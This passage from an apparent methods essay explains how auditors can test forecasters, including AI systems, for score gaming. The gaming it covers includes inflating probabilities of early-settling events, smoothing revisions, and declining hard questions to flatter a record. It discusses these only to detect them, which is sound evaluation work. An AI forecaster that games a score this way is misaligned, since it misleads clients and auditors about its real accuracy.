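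Skill at short horizons may not carry over to long ones. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 AI models to forecast quantities in a computer strategy game. At the shortest horizon, more capable models gave better forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At the longest horizon, the correlation was −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). Forecasts of pre-vaccine measles cases showed a similar reversal, from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.42 at sixteen weeks. The more capable models expected rapid growth to continue and were badly wrong when it stopped.

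This reversal seems specific to quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. It didn't appear for influenza, and more capable models did better on yes/no questions about the same game. The reversal occurred without any gaming, so an honest adviser's short-range record can also mislead clients.

### Comparing scores at matched horizons

A plain average can rank two advisers in the wrong order if they forecast at different horizons. In this invented example, adviser B is more accurate at both horizons but has the worse average, because most of B's forecasts are made six months ahead.

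| | One week ahead | Six months ahead | Plain average | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 0.08 (80 forecasts) | 0.22 (20 forecasts) | 0.108 | 0.15 |
| Adviser B | 0.06 (20 forecasts) | 0.20 (80 forecasts) | 0.172 | 0.13 |

To make a fair comparison, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a few horizons in advance, such as 7, 30 and 180 days before the scheduled settlement date.
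2. For each question, find the adviser's most recent forecast as of each of those dates.
3. Compare it with other people's forecasts of the same question on the same date.
4. Average the differences at each horizon, then combine the horizons using weights chosen in advance.

Some questions settle before the 30-day or 7-day mark and drop out at that point. This doesn't bias a calibration test, because the adviser knew which questions were still open when forecasting. But the 7-day average covers fewer questions than the 180-day average, so an auditor measuring how accuracy changes with horizon should use the same questions at every horizon.

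The auditor can also compute separate scores for the adviser's first and last forecasts on each question. If the adviser beats others on last forecasts but not on first ones, the advantage comes from late updating. This could be gaming, but a diligent adviser also updates when news arrives. A client who needs advice early should give the first forecasts more weight.

### The reward for predicting an early event

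Some events, such as election results, can happen only on a scheduled date, while others, such as resignations or volcanic eruptions, can happen at any time before a deadline. Forecasts are usually scored as soon as the answer is known, so a question about an unscheduled event can settle "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline. An impatient forecaster therefore has a reason to overstate the chance that the event will happen, and Hoga and Lehmann calculate by how much.

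Their example is a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. The question is whether she will win the match. Let p be the probability that she does, and e the probability that she does so early, by winning game two. The forecaster values a score received after game two at 1 + r times the same score received after game three. Under the Brier score, the best report is

G = (p + er) / (1 + er).

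Suppose p is 0.5, e is 0.2 and r is 0.5. Alice wins early with probability 0.2, which counts 1.5 times, so its effective weight is 0.3. She wins late with probability 0.3, which gets its ordinary weight. The forecaster therefore minimises

0.6(1 − G)² + 0.5G²,

and the best report is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. If the forecaster is patient (r = 0) or Alice can't win early (e = 0), the best report is the honest 0.5.

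If the question asks whether Bob will win, the incentive reverses. Bob can lose early but can't win early, so the best report falls to about 0.455. If an event can either happen or be ruled out early, the direction of the incentive depends on which is more likely.

Hoga and Lehmann extend the result to forecasts of when something will happen. Suppose an event is equally likely at any moment in the coming year. An honest forecaster gives it a 50% chance of happening within six months. With a continuous discount rate of 1 per year, the best report is about 62%. As the discount rate increases without limit, the best report puts all the probability on the earliest possible moment.

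The gain from misreporting can be small. In the match example, misreporting improves the forecaster's discounted expected score by only 0.0023, even though r = 0.5 is a steep discount, so it isn't clear that real forecasters would bother.

### The evidence from Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this distortion on Metaculus, which awards points soon after a question settles. They classified by hand the platform's 2,005 suitable yes/no questions as of August 2024. Of these, 775 were about scheduled events, 798 could settle early only as "yes", 197 could settle early only as "no", and 235 were ambiguous.

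Nobody can observe what these forecasters believed, so Hoga and Lehmann compared calibration on the two main groups of events, scheduled and unscheduled. When forecasters gave a 25% probability, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and unscheduled events 17.1%.

But the two groups differed in other ways. Elections accounted for 25% of forecasts on scheduled events and 3% of those on unscheduled ones, and different people may have chosen different questions. Hoga and Lehmann therefore gave more weight to forecasts on topics that were rare in their group, and compared each forecaster's calibration on one kind of event with the same person's calibration on the other. They used 202 forecasters who had each made forecasts on at least 40 events of each kind.

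A line fitted for each person relates how often events happened to the stated probability. The average slope was 1.067 on scheduled events, close to the ideal of 1, and 0.129 lower on unscheduled events (standard error 0.012). According to the fitted lines, events that happen 30% of the time get an average forecast of 32.9% if scheduled and 36.4% if unscheduled. For events that happen 70% of the time, the averages are about 70% and 79%. The straight line fits poorly near the top of the scale, where it implies an impossible forecast of 100.4% for unscheduled events that happen 90% of the time.

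The difference in calibration is convincing, but the explanation for it is less so. If the whole cause were that forecasters weight early scores by a factor k, they would report k times the honest odds, under both the Brier score and the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses. If the forecasts of scheduled events are honest, the fitted figures imply a k of about 1.17 for events that happen 30% of the time and 1.59 for those that happen 70% of the time. Forecasters would have to value points for an early event 17% to 59% more than points at the deadline, which is a large difference for points on a website when the median forecast looked only 118 days ahead.

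Hoga and Lehmann suspect instead that forecasters distort their reports less than their impatience alone would lead them to, because people like to be honest. If so, they must be even more impatient than these figures imply.

An honest mistake could produce the same pattern. People may underestimate how often plans are delayed, or find it easier to imagine an event than months in which nothing happens. The AI models in Bosse and colleagues' test also overestimated the chance that institutions would carry out their plans on time, though the models had no evident reward for early success.

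The best evidence against a simple mistake of this kind comes from the 197 events that could be ruled out early but not confirmed early, such as Germany winning the 2018 World Cup. Impatient forecasters should understate the probability of these events, and the forecasts were lower than those for scheduled events that happened equally often. But the pattern was less clear, and most of the questions were about sports competitions, where forecasters may have other biases.

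Impatience should also matter more when the deadline is further away. Hoga and Lehmann's estimates imply that, for first forecasts, unscheduled events given a 50% chance happened about 5.4 percentage points less often than scheduled ones. For last forecasts, the gap was about 3.3 points. This fits their theory, but people who underestimate delays would also correct themselves as the deadline approached.

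A platform could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning forecasters to receive their scores either when the event happens or on the scheduled date. Impatience should inflate forecasts only in the group with early scoring, while a mistaken belief would affect both groups. Hoga and Lehmann recommend delaying all scores until a fixed date as the simplest remedy, although forecasters may care little about a date decades away. Even with delayed scores, a pundit whose prediction comes true early will get credit immediately.

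### Questions that settle early

An auditor who mishandles questions that settle early can easily hide this kind of gaming or create a false sign of it. Suppose an honest adviser gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening within two years, spread evenly over that time. After one year, about 10 events have happened and the other 90 questions are still open. An auditor who looks only at the settled questions will find that all 10 events happened, so the adviser's 20% forecasts will seem far too low.

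Lehmann found this bias in the Metaculus record. It makes forecasts look too low, so it can hide an adviser's inflated forecasts. On questions that can resolve early only as "no", the bias is reversed and makes honest forecasts look inflated.

Sorting questions by how long they actually took to settle is also a mistake. Suppose the auditor waits two years, then divides the 100 questions into those that settled in the first year and those that stayed open longer. All 10 events in the early group happened, compared with only about 10 of the other 90, or 11%. The honest forecasts of 20% look nearly twice as high as they should be for the later group, as if the adviser had exaggerated the chance of an event to get an early reward.

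Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Even this forecaster's probabilities appeared too low whenever some scheduled dates were still in the future, and the error disappeared once every date had passed.

In Lehmann's Metaculus data of 435,259 forecasts, the 35 early-settling events that distorted calibration were only 1.7% of all events. A young platform with many long-range questions would have a higher proportion of such events and probably a larger bias.

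The auditor can avoid both mistakes by applying Lehmann's filter, which keeps only questions whose scheduled date has passed, and then sorting by scheduled horizon. But this can mean a long wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, which gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7. In 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes in that area reached magnitude 7.1. A critic can't fairly count that against the forecast until the 30 years end in 2038. Lehmann suggests asking for a separate probability for each year, which would let an auditor test the early years without waiting for the later ones.

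### Whether one revision predicts the next

Revisions can provide evidence about long-range forecasts before the questions settle. The revision test described earlier compares an adviser's changes with a consensus, but an auditor can also compare them with the adviser's own earlier changes. Nordhaus (1987) pointed out in *Forecasting Efficiency* that if a forecast already uses all the available information, its next revision should be unrelated to its past ones. In 50 of his 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, successive revisions were positively correlated, so one upward revision tended to precede another.

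An adviser who wants to look consistent could produce this pattern by revising her forecast gradually after she changes her mind. Suppose her belief jumps from 40% to 80% and stays there, but each month she moves her forecast only halfway to her belief. She reports 40%, 60%, 70% and 75%. Each revision is in the same direction as the one before and half the size.

More generally, let s be the share of the remaining distance that she covers each time, f her forecast and m her belief. Then

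fₜ − fₜ₋₁ = (1 − s)(fₜ₋₁ − fₜ₋₂) + s(mₜ − mₜ₋₁).

The auditor regresses each revision on the previous one. Changes in an honest belief are unpredictable, so the slope estimates 1 − s. The slope is 0.5 in this example and zero for an adviser who reports her full belief every time.

Smoothing makes the adviser's forecasts less accurate. If she reports 60% when she believes 80%, her expected Brier score worsens by 0.04. Smoothing therefore makes sense only if clients dislike visible changes of mind more than they dislike errors, or if consistency counts in her favor in the official record.

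Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, studied about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters from 1978 to 1982. They suggested that forecasters may revise slowly because they dislike appearing inconsistent, but that slow processing of news would also explain the slow revisions. An adviser who takes three months to absorb a report has the same record as one who absorbs it immediately but revises just as slowly.

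Comparing the adviser with others who saw the same news helps measure the delay. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), for example, compares the change in a model's forecast after a news item with the change in human forecasts. This comparison doesn't reveal the motive for the delay, but if the adviser is an AI, an auditor could give the latest news to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the earlier forecasts. If the fresh copy forecasts 80% and the original forecasts 60%, the earlier forecasts are probably limiting the original's update.

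Negative correlation means revisions tend to reverse. An adviser who makes dramatic changes to attract attention and then quietly undoes them would show it, but so would one who sincerely overreacts to news. Random error also produces it, as in Clements's model. A single question may have too few revisions for a useful test, so Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed combining revisions from several questions.

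Unscheduled events can cause a false alarm here too. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within ten weeks, with the same risk each week until it happens. If nothing happens, the honest forecast falls to 46% after one week, 29% after five and 7% after nine. These revisions all go in the same direction, so they look predictable if the data leave out the jump to 100% on questions where the event happens. The auditor should therefore add the outcome to the end of every path as a final revision to 0% or 100%.

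With the outcomes included, the average revision can also expose a forecaster who inflates the chance of an early event. In the match example, the impatient forecaster starts at 54.5%. With probability 0.2, Alice wins game two and the forecast rises to 100%. Otherwise only one settlement date remains, so the forecaster no longer has an incentive to exaggerate and reports the honest 37.5%. The next forecast averages 50%, so the average revision is −4.5 points, whereas honest revisions would average zero. An adviser who sincerely underestimated the chance of delay would show a similar decline.

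### Movement and uncertainty

An honest adviser's forecasts should move a lot only if the adviser is learning a lot. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast f, and uncertainty as f(1 − f), which is also the Brier score an honest forecaster expects. Over any period, an honest and rational forecaster's movement should on average equal the reduction in uncertainty. If the question settles, uncertainty ends at zero, so total movement should on average equal the initial uncertainty.

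The two coin tosses provide a short example. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the coins land heads then tails, the forecast goes from 25% to 50% to 0%, and its movement is

0.25² + 0.50² = 0.3125.

This exceeds the initial uncertainty, but the forecaster has done nothing wrong. Two heads would produce the same movement, since the forecast would go from 25% to 50% to 100%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast falls to 0% and movement is only 0.0625. The high and low results are equally likely, so the average movement is exactly 0.1875.

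For a single revision from f to f′, the excess of movement over uncertainty reduction simplifies to

(2f − 1)(f − f′).

A revision's excess movement is the squared change in the forecast minus the resulting fall in p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. It is positive if the forecast moves back towards 50% and negative if it moves further away. The auditor averages excess movement over all revisions and divides the average by its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin advise using this test only if total movement is at least 3, because many tiny revisions can make the usual normal approximation unreliable.

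An adviser who smooths her revisions moves her forecast too little. Suppose her belief starts at 40%, and news then sends it to either 80% or 0% with equal probability. If she reports honestly until the question settles, her movement averages 0.24, equal to her initial uncertainty. If she instead covers half the remaining distance to her new belief in each of three reports before settlement, her movement averages about 0.135. Honest forecasters can also move too little, by underreacting to news or by clinging to what they already believe.

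Too much movement could come from an adviser who makes dramatic revisions to get noticed, but it could equally come from overreacting to news or forgetting earlier evidence. For example, a forecaster might start at 50% and get a series of independent clues, each of which points to the right answer 75% of the time. If he remembers only the latest clue, he will always say 75% or 25% and never become more certain. A calibration test would miss this, because each clue is right 75% of the time and he is therefore perfectly calibrated at every horizon. But after 20 clues and the final outcome, his movement will average about 2, roughly eight times his initial uncertainty of 0.25.

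Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts of geopolitical events by 3,408 people between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. Excess movement also appeared to be a personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with that in the second half. But the organisers paid these people for taking part, not for accuracy, so they had little reason to game a score.

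Forecasts also move too much or too little where nobody has a reputation to protect. A baseball website's algorithmic estimates of each team's chance of winning moved about 7% too little. A gap of this size in an adviser's record is therefore weak evidence of strategy.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The same honest adviser could therefore revise forecasts too much during a long election campaign full of minor stories and too little after a decisive court ruling. Comparing advisers on the same questions over the same dates reduces this problem.

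Random error adds about twice its variance to movement with each revision. If an AI system's answers vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points from run to run, 50 daily forecasts add about 0.09 to its movement, compared with an initial uncertainty of at most 0.25. Averaging several runs each day would reduce this error. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies a movement test to AI agents and corrects it for noise in their stated beliefs.

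The same study uses a simpler check from *Martingale Score* (2025), which regresses the change in a model's belief on the belief it started with. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means the model tends to become more convinced of whatever it already thought likely. The biochemical study uses the previous belief to predict the current one, so that random error in the current belief doesn't distort the result.

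### Bounds that link several horizons

An adviser may want to make bold predictions while scoring is years away and retreat to safer ones as the deadline approaches. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, developed tests that can detect this. If forecasts use information well, their average squared error on the same events should never be larger at a short horizon than at a long one. The variance of the forecasts should never be smaller at the short horizon, because an adviser with little information has little reason to predict anything far from the average.

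In the coin example, the forecast before any toss is 25%, so its variance is zero and its expected squared error is 0.1875. After one toss, the forecast is either 0% or 50%, with a variance of 0.0625 and an expected squared error of 0.125. After both tosses, the variance is 0.1875 and the expected squared error is zero. At each stage, the variance and the expected squared error add up to 0.1875, the variance of the outcome.

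Suppose an adviser forecasts 40 events, giving half of them 10% and half 90% a year ahead. One month before the deadline, the forecasts are 40% and 60%. Their variance has fallen from 0.16 to 0.01, when it should have stayed the same or risen. An auditor can see this before any of the questions settle. The adviser may have made extreme forecasts to get attention while they were safe from scoring, but sincere overconfidence about distant events could produce the same pattern.

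The auditor should compare forecasts of the same events at each horizon, counting the forecast for any event that settles early as 0% or 100% from then on. If the long-horizon questions differ from the short-horizon ones, an honest adviser's forecasts can be more spread out a year ahead than at shorter horizons because some of the long-horizon questions have obvious answers.

Patton and Timmermann also derive an upper bound on the size of revisions. The variance of a revision should be no more than twice its covariance with the outcome, so large revisions must be in the right direction often enough to justify their size. In a related regression, the auditor predicts the outcome from the adviser's longest-range forecast and all the later revisions. Each should have a coefficient of 1. With a single revision, an adviser who reports only half of a justified change will have a coefficient of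 2 on that revision, while one who doubles it will have a coefficient of 0.5.

Patton and Timmermann applied their tests to the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts of growth and inflation. Conventional tests often found nothing wrong, but the tests that combined horizons detected that the forecasts didn't make the best use of information. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) extends Nordhaus's idea of testing forecast revisions to cover forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. Like some of Patton and Timmermann's tests, this approach doesn't require outcomes.

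Tests that don't use outcomes are useful for long-range questions, but they check only whether an adviser's forecasts are consistent with each other. Patton and Timmermann point out that someone could invent an artificial data series, forecast it rationally and present the results as forecasts of the real economy. The variances would rise as they should and the revisions would be unpredictable, even though the forecasts had nothing to do with the economy.

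## Comparing answered and declined questions

Calibration and revision tests can't detect an adviser who answers honestly but declines every question that looks likely to hurt the score. To check for this, an auditor needs a list of every question the adviser was offered, with the date of each offer and the consensus at the time.

The list of answered and declined questions should come from the clients or the platform, because an adviser could leave out the ones they declined. For an AI system, it could be a log of every request, including those it refused and those on which it crashed. The list should also show any forecasts the adviser later deleted. On a public platform with thousands of open questions, an unanswered question is only weak evidence that the adviser avoided it, unless they probably saw it.

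An auditor without a list of the questions clients offered can still look for gaps in a regular series. The Federal Reserve normally has eight scheduled meetings a year, so an adviser who forecast six of that year's interest-rate decisions should be able to explain the other two. The consensus's score on the answered questions also shows whether they were easy, but not whether the adviser or the clients chose them. Comparing the adviser's questions with those that similar advisers answered has the same weakness. An auditor who knows only how many questions clients offered can calculate the widest bounds described below. Without that number, the auditor can't tell whether 300 good forecasts came from 300 offers or 3,000.

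### Difficulty, horizon and topic

Suppose clients offer an adviser 400 yes/no questions and the adviser answers 300. Before any question settles, the auditor can compare the answered and declined questions by topic, scheduled horizon and the uncertainty of the consensus, c(1 − c). In this example, the easy questions have a consensus near 5% or 95%, and the hard ones have a consensus of 50%.

| | Offered | Answered | Declined | Share answered |
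|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, c(1 − c) = 0.05 | 250 | 225 | 25 | 90% |
| Hard questions, c(1 − c) = 0.25 | 150 | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| Average c(1 − c) | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.20 | |

On average, the declined questions were twice as uncertain as the answered ones. The difference of 0.10 is ten times its standard error of 0.01. It is too large to be due to chance, but a preference for certain topics might explain it.

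The auditor should use the consensus at the time of the offer for both groups. Using the consensus at the time of the answer would create a false alarm. Prices tend to move towards 0 or 1 as news arrives, so an adviser who picked questions at random but took a month to answer would seem to have picked easy ones.

The consensus can also change because other forecasters decline to answer. If four forecasters say 20%, 20%, 20% and 60%, their average is 30%. If the fourth skips the next round, the average falls to 20% even though nobody has changed their mind. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. More than 130 forecasters have taken part since it began, over half of them irregularly. Carrying forward an absent forecaster's last answer avoids the jump but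 ignores any news since then. Johnson and colleagues instead use the forecasts of those who responded to estimate what the absent forecaster would have said. An auditor could also avoid the problem by using a market price instead of the consensus.

Difficulty, horizon and topic often go together, so the next step is to separate them with a regression:

log-odds of answering = a + b₁c(1 − c) + b₂h + topic effects,

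where h is the horizon. With uncertainty alone in the regression, the example gives a b₁ of about −11, because the log-odds of answering fall from 2.2 to 0 as uncertainty rises by 0.20. If the adviser declines everything more than a year away, and those questions are mostly hard, adding the horizon will bring b₁ closer to zero. The topic effects do the same for an adviser who avoids, say, all questions about drug trials. The standard errors should treat questions about the same event as a group, because an adviser who declines one question about an election will probably decline the others.

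Once the outcomes are known, the auditor compares the consensus's own Brier score on the two sets. Suppose it is 0.10 on the answered questions and 0.20 on the declined ones. If scores vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the gap is

0.15 × √(1/300 + 1/100) = 0.017,

so the gap is about 5.8 standard errors. This is weaker evidence than the earlier comparison because outcomes add luck.

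The scores are still worth checking because the consensus may have been more or less reliable than it looked. The auditor can subtract c(1 − c) from the consensus's squared error on each question, then compare the average remainders for the answered and declined questions. In the example, both averages are zero, so the uncertainty visible in the consensus explains the whole gap. If the consensus had scored 0.26 on the declined questions, the adviser might have recognised which prices were unreliable and avoided those questions.

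### Filling in the missing forecasts

On the 300 questions the adviser in the example answered, the adviser has a Brier score of 0.09 and the consensus has 0.10, so the adviser leads by 0.01. Comparing the adviser's 0.09 with the consensus score of 0.125 on all 400 questions would give a lead of 0.035, but most of that comes from the choice of questions.

One way to put the adviser and the consensus on the same list is to give the adviser the consensus's score on the declined questions. The adviser's average is then

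(300 × 0.09 + 100 × 0.20)/400 = 0.1175,

compared with 0.125 for the consensus. The lead shrinks to 0.0075.

*A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) describes the Accuracy Score of Cultivate Labs, which provides the software for the forecasting site GJopen. The score compares a forecaster's daily Brier score with the median forecaster's. A day without a forecast adds nothing, which has the same effect as matching the median that day. Forecasters therefore have a reason to decline whenever they expect to do worse than the median. This may suit a client who can use the consensus forecast for the declined questions, but the score doesn't show how the forecaster would have done on them.

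The auditor can also calculate bounds that assume nothing about the missing forecasts. A Brier score can't be below 0 or above 1, so the adviser's average over all 400 questions must be between

(300 × 0.09 + 100 × 0)/400 = 0.0675

and

(300 × 0.09 + 100 × 1)/400 = 0.3175.

The distance between the bounds always equals the share of questions declined, here 25%, which is too wide to show whether the adviser would have beaten the consensus. But the upper bound assumes the adviser would have been certain and wrong on all 100 declined questions. Forecasting 50% guarantees a score of 0.25 on any question, and doing so on every declined question would have given the adviser an overall average of 0.13.

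A more useful figure is the average score on the declined questions that would leave the adviser tied with the consensus over the full list. That score is 0.23, which is 0.03 worse than the consensus scored on the same questions. A client can then consider whether the adviser would have done worse than 0.23.

The way missing forecasts are filled in also affects what advisers do. Schuler and colleagues propose giving forecasters the worst possible score for each day without a forecast, with more weight on later days. Suppose a question is open for two days, and a forecaster stays silent on the first and gives 75% to the correct answer on the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, their method gives a score of 0.45. Saying 50% on both days would have scored 0.25. Forecasters would have a strong reason to answer, but many of those answers might be uninformative.

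ForecastBench fills missing forecasts with 0.5, so declining a question has the same effect as forecasting 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. An honest forecaster's expected score is never worse than that, so declining can't improve the expected plain Brier score. The benchmark's 95% coverage rule also limits how many forecasts need filling.

However, scoring missing forecasts as 0.5 can make a technical failure look like bad forecasting. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested AI agents with and without a running summary of their evidence and current probability. The model Kimi K2.5 submitted forecasts on 82.4% of market questions with the summary but only 6.2% without it. Failed runs without the summary counted as 0.5, while failed runs with it kept their latest intermediate forecast. Murphy left the comparison out of the main results because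 it mixed forecast quality with recovery from failures. An auditor should therefore record crashes separately from refusals. Crashes aren't necessarily random either, since a system may fail more often on questions that need a long search.

### What good forecasters choose to answer

Declining a question can show good judgement. An adviser who knows the car industry but not banking may help clients more by declining a question about bank profits than by guessing. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists the rate at which people skip impossible questions, those with no correct answer, among the possible signs of forecasting skill.

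Participants in the Good Judgment Project could choose which questions to answer, and they had a motive to be selective because they knew the goal was to minimise their average Brier score on those questions. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, report that almost 66% of the possible forecasts in three years of the project's data were missing. They assume that people prefer questions that seem easy or that fall within their expertise. Only the preference for easy questions is gaming, but they assume that selecting questions in these ways usually makes people's scores overstate their ability.

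Psychologists have tried to separate skill from question difficulty using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each answer as the result of a person's ability and the features of the question. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted the method to forecasts. A simplified version, which Schuler and colleagues set out, is

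yᵢq = βq + τqdᵢq + λqθᵢ + eᵢq.

Here yᵢq is the probability that person i gave to the actual outcome of question q, converted to the probit scale, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The person's skill is θᵢ, and λq is how much skill helps on that question. The question's easiness just before it settles is βq, τq is how much easiness changes with each additional day before settlement, and dᵢq is the number of days before settlement. The error term is eᵢq.

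Suppose λq is 0.5 and two forecasters, with skills of 1 and −1, answer just before settlement. On a question with an easiness of 0, the model predicts that the more skilled forecaster will give the correct outcome a probability of 69% and the less skilled one 31%. If the easiness is −1, it predicts 31% and 7%. Giving the correct outcome 31% therefore suggests low skill on the first question and high skill on the second.

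The full dataset in this earlier study covered 1,593 people and 199 questions from September 2011 to April 2013. The model treated missing forecasts as missing at random, which Merkle and colleagues thought unlikely in the full data, so they used only 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 questions. This avoided most of the problem of question choice but left out the people whose choices would be most informative.

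In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (2017), Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues extended the model to include each person's choice of questions as well as their forecasts. They found that good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, and that including these choices gave better estimates of ability than using the forecasts alone. Johnson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the European Central Bank's survey, where forecasters who took part more often made smaller errors.

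These results make it less likely that good forecasting records usually come from answering few questions. They don't show that good forecasters are more willing to take hard questions, because someone can answer many questions and still skip the hardest ones. They also don't show why good forecasters answer more. Skilled people may enjoy forecasting more, or practice may make people better at it.

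A long list of answers also doesn't prove skill. Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could encourage people to take part by using their choices about which questions to answer in estimating their ability. But an adviser who knew that answering more questions raises the estimate could copy the consensus on every question they would otherwise decline.

### Distinguishing good judgement from gaming

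An honest specialist and an adviser who avoids difficult questions may decline the same share of questions. To distinguish them, the auditor can start by asking for reasons in advance. An adviser who says "I don't forecast drug trials" before seeing any questions is more credible than one who says it after declining a hard question. If no such rule covers a question, the adviser should record a reason when declining it, before the outcome is known.

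The auditor can then check whether the adviser keeps to those limits. Suppose an adviser claims to know nothing about drug trials, and clients offer 40 questions about them. If the adviser answers 18 of the 20 with prices near 0% or 100% but only 2 of the 20 with prices near 50%, lack of expertise doesn't explain the pattern well. An adviser who really lacked expertise would decline most of the easy questions too. The limits should also stay the same after a run of bad results. An adviser may sensibly give up on a topic, but the old forecasts should stay in the record.

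An adviser who consistently answers only certain kinds of questions may still benefit from that limit, because they can choose a specialty that happens to be easy. The consensus forecast's score on the answered questions will show how easy it is.

The most direct check is to make the adviser answer a random sample of the declined questions. The auditor should draw the sample after the adviser has declined, and ask for answers promptly so that later news doesn't help. Suppose the adviser must answer 30 of the 100 declined questions and scores 0.26 on them, while the consensus scores 0.20. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, the gap of 0.06 is about 2.2 standard errors. The adviser's estimated average over all 400 questions is

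(300 × 0.09 + 100 × 0.26)/400 = 0.1325,

which is worse than the consensus's 0.125.

That result supports the honest explanation. The adviser did worse than the consensus on the declined questions, so declining them spared clients some bad advice. If the adviser had scored 0.19, their lead over the consensus would have been the same 0.01 as on the answered questions. Lack of expertise would then be hard to believe as the reason for declining, and clients would have missed useful forecasts on the questions where they were most uncertain.

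An adviser who knows how the sample is used could deliberately answer it badly to make declining look justified. To prevent that, the auditor should include the sampled answers in the official score. If the sample covers 30% of declined questions, each sampled answer should count 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times so that the sample represents all the declined questions. Declining a question then doesn't change its expected contribution to the adviser's total, so avoiding hard questions no longer improves the expected score.

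A larger sample gives a more reliable estimate but takes more of the adviser's time. If the adviser is an AI system, it may be practical to run it on every declined question, using the same version and only information from before the original deadline. The adviser could still copy the consensus on the declined questions. In that case, the consensus would have been an accurate substitute for the missing forecasts, and the adviser had nothing to add on those questions.

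### Difficulty-adjusted scores

Auditors often have to compare advisers who answered different questions and can't be made to answer more. Murphy found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance in his tests of AI forecasters. The simplest solution is to compare advisers only on questions they all answered. But Bo and colleagues point out that this set may shrink as the number of forecasters grows, and that specialists in different industries may have no questions in common.

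Another solution is to standardise the scores. For each question, the auditor subtracts the average Brier score of everyone who answered it and divides by the standard deviation of their scores. However, the standardised score depends on who answered. If only the best forecasters attempt a hard question, their average score will be good and the question will look easier than it was.

A two-way fixed-effects model allows for this by estimating the forecasters and the questions together:

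Brier scoreᵢq = αᵢ + γq + εᵢq.

Here αᵢ is forecaster i's performance after adjusting for question difficulty, γq is the difficulty of question q, and εᵢq is everything else. As with the Brier score, a lower α is better.

Suppose adviser A scores 0.04 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, while adviser B scores 0.24 on question 2 and 0.40 on question 3. On question 2, the only one both answered, B scored 0.04 worse than A. The model therefore estimates B's α as 0.04 higher than A's and question 3 as very hard. Their plain averages, 0.12 and 0.32, make B look far worse because they ignore the difficulty of the questions.

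If A and B had no questions in common, the model would need other forecasters to connect them, such as a third adviser who answered some of A's questions and some of B's. The result becomes less certain as the chain of comparisons gets longer. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so comparing them depended on other models whose questions linked the two.

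ForecastBench uses this two-way model for questions it generates from data series, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen by a certain date. For market questions on its main leaderboard, it sets γ to the market price's squared error, so forecasters don't need to have answered any of the same questions.

This adjustment put the superforecasters ahead of the market. Dominus gives their Brier score on market questions as 0.0830, worse than the market's average of about 0.077 across the whole benchmark. But the market scored 0.1003 on the questions the superforecasters answered. A plain comparison of averages would have ranked them below someone who copied the latest price on every question in the benchmark.

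The Forecasting Research Institute checked its method by simulating forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports that the ranking by difficulty-adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the ranking by true skill, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. Metaculus's Peer Score, which compares forecasters with others on the same question, reached 0.81. The adjustment is a large improvement when forecasters answer different questions.

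In a simulation by Bo and colleagues, item response models also estimated forecasters' skill well when many forecasts were missing. With 80% missing, the correlation between estimated and true skill was 0.88 if the forecasts were missing at random, and 0.85 if the chance of answering depended on a forecaster's skill. But the simulation didn't include forecasters who avoided questions because they were hard.

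An estimate of skill can also give an adviser a reason to exaggerate. Merkle and colleagues found that their earlier model rewarded correct extreme forecasts and only lightly penalised wrong ones. The person with the highest estimated skill often forecast 0% or 100%, while the person with the best Brier score was more cautious. Bo and colleagues built the Brier score into their own model so that its estimates would reflect the scoring rule participants had been told about.

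### When the adjustment favours hard questions

The market adjustment is fair to forecasters, whichever questions they choose, only if their scores worsen as much as the market's on harder questions. In August 2026, Dominus tested this on 423,396 forecasts of settled market questions. When the market's Brier score rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only 0.674. Subtracting the full market score therefore overcorrects, improving the adjusted score by 0.326 for each one-unit rise in the market's score.

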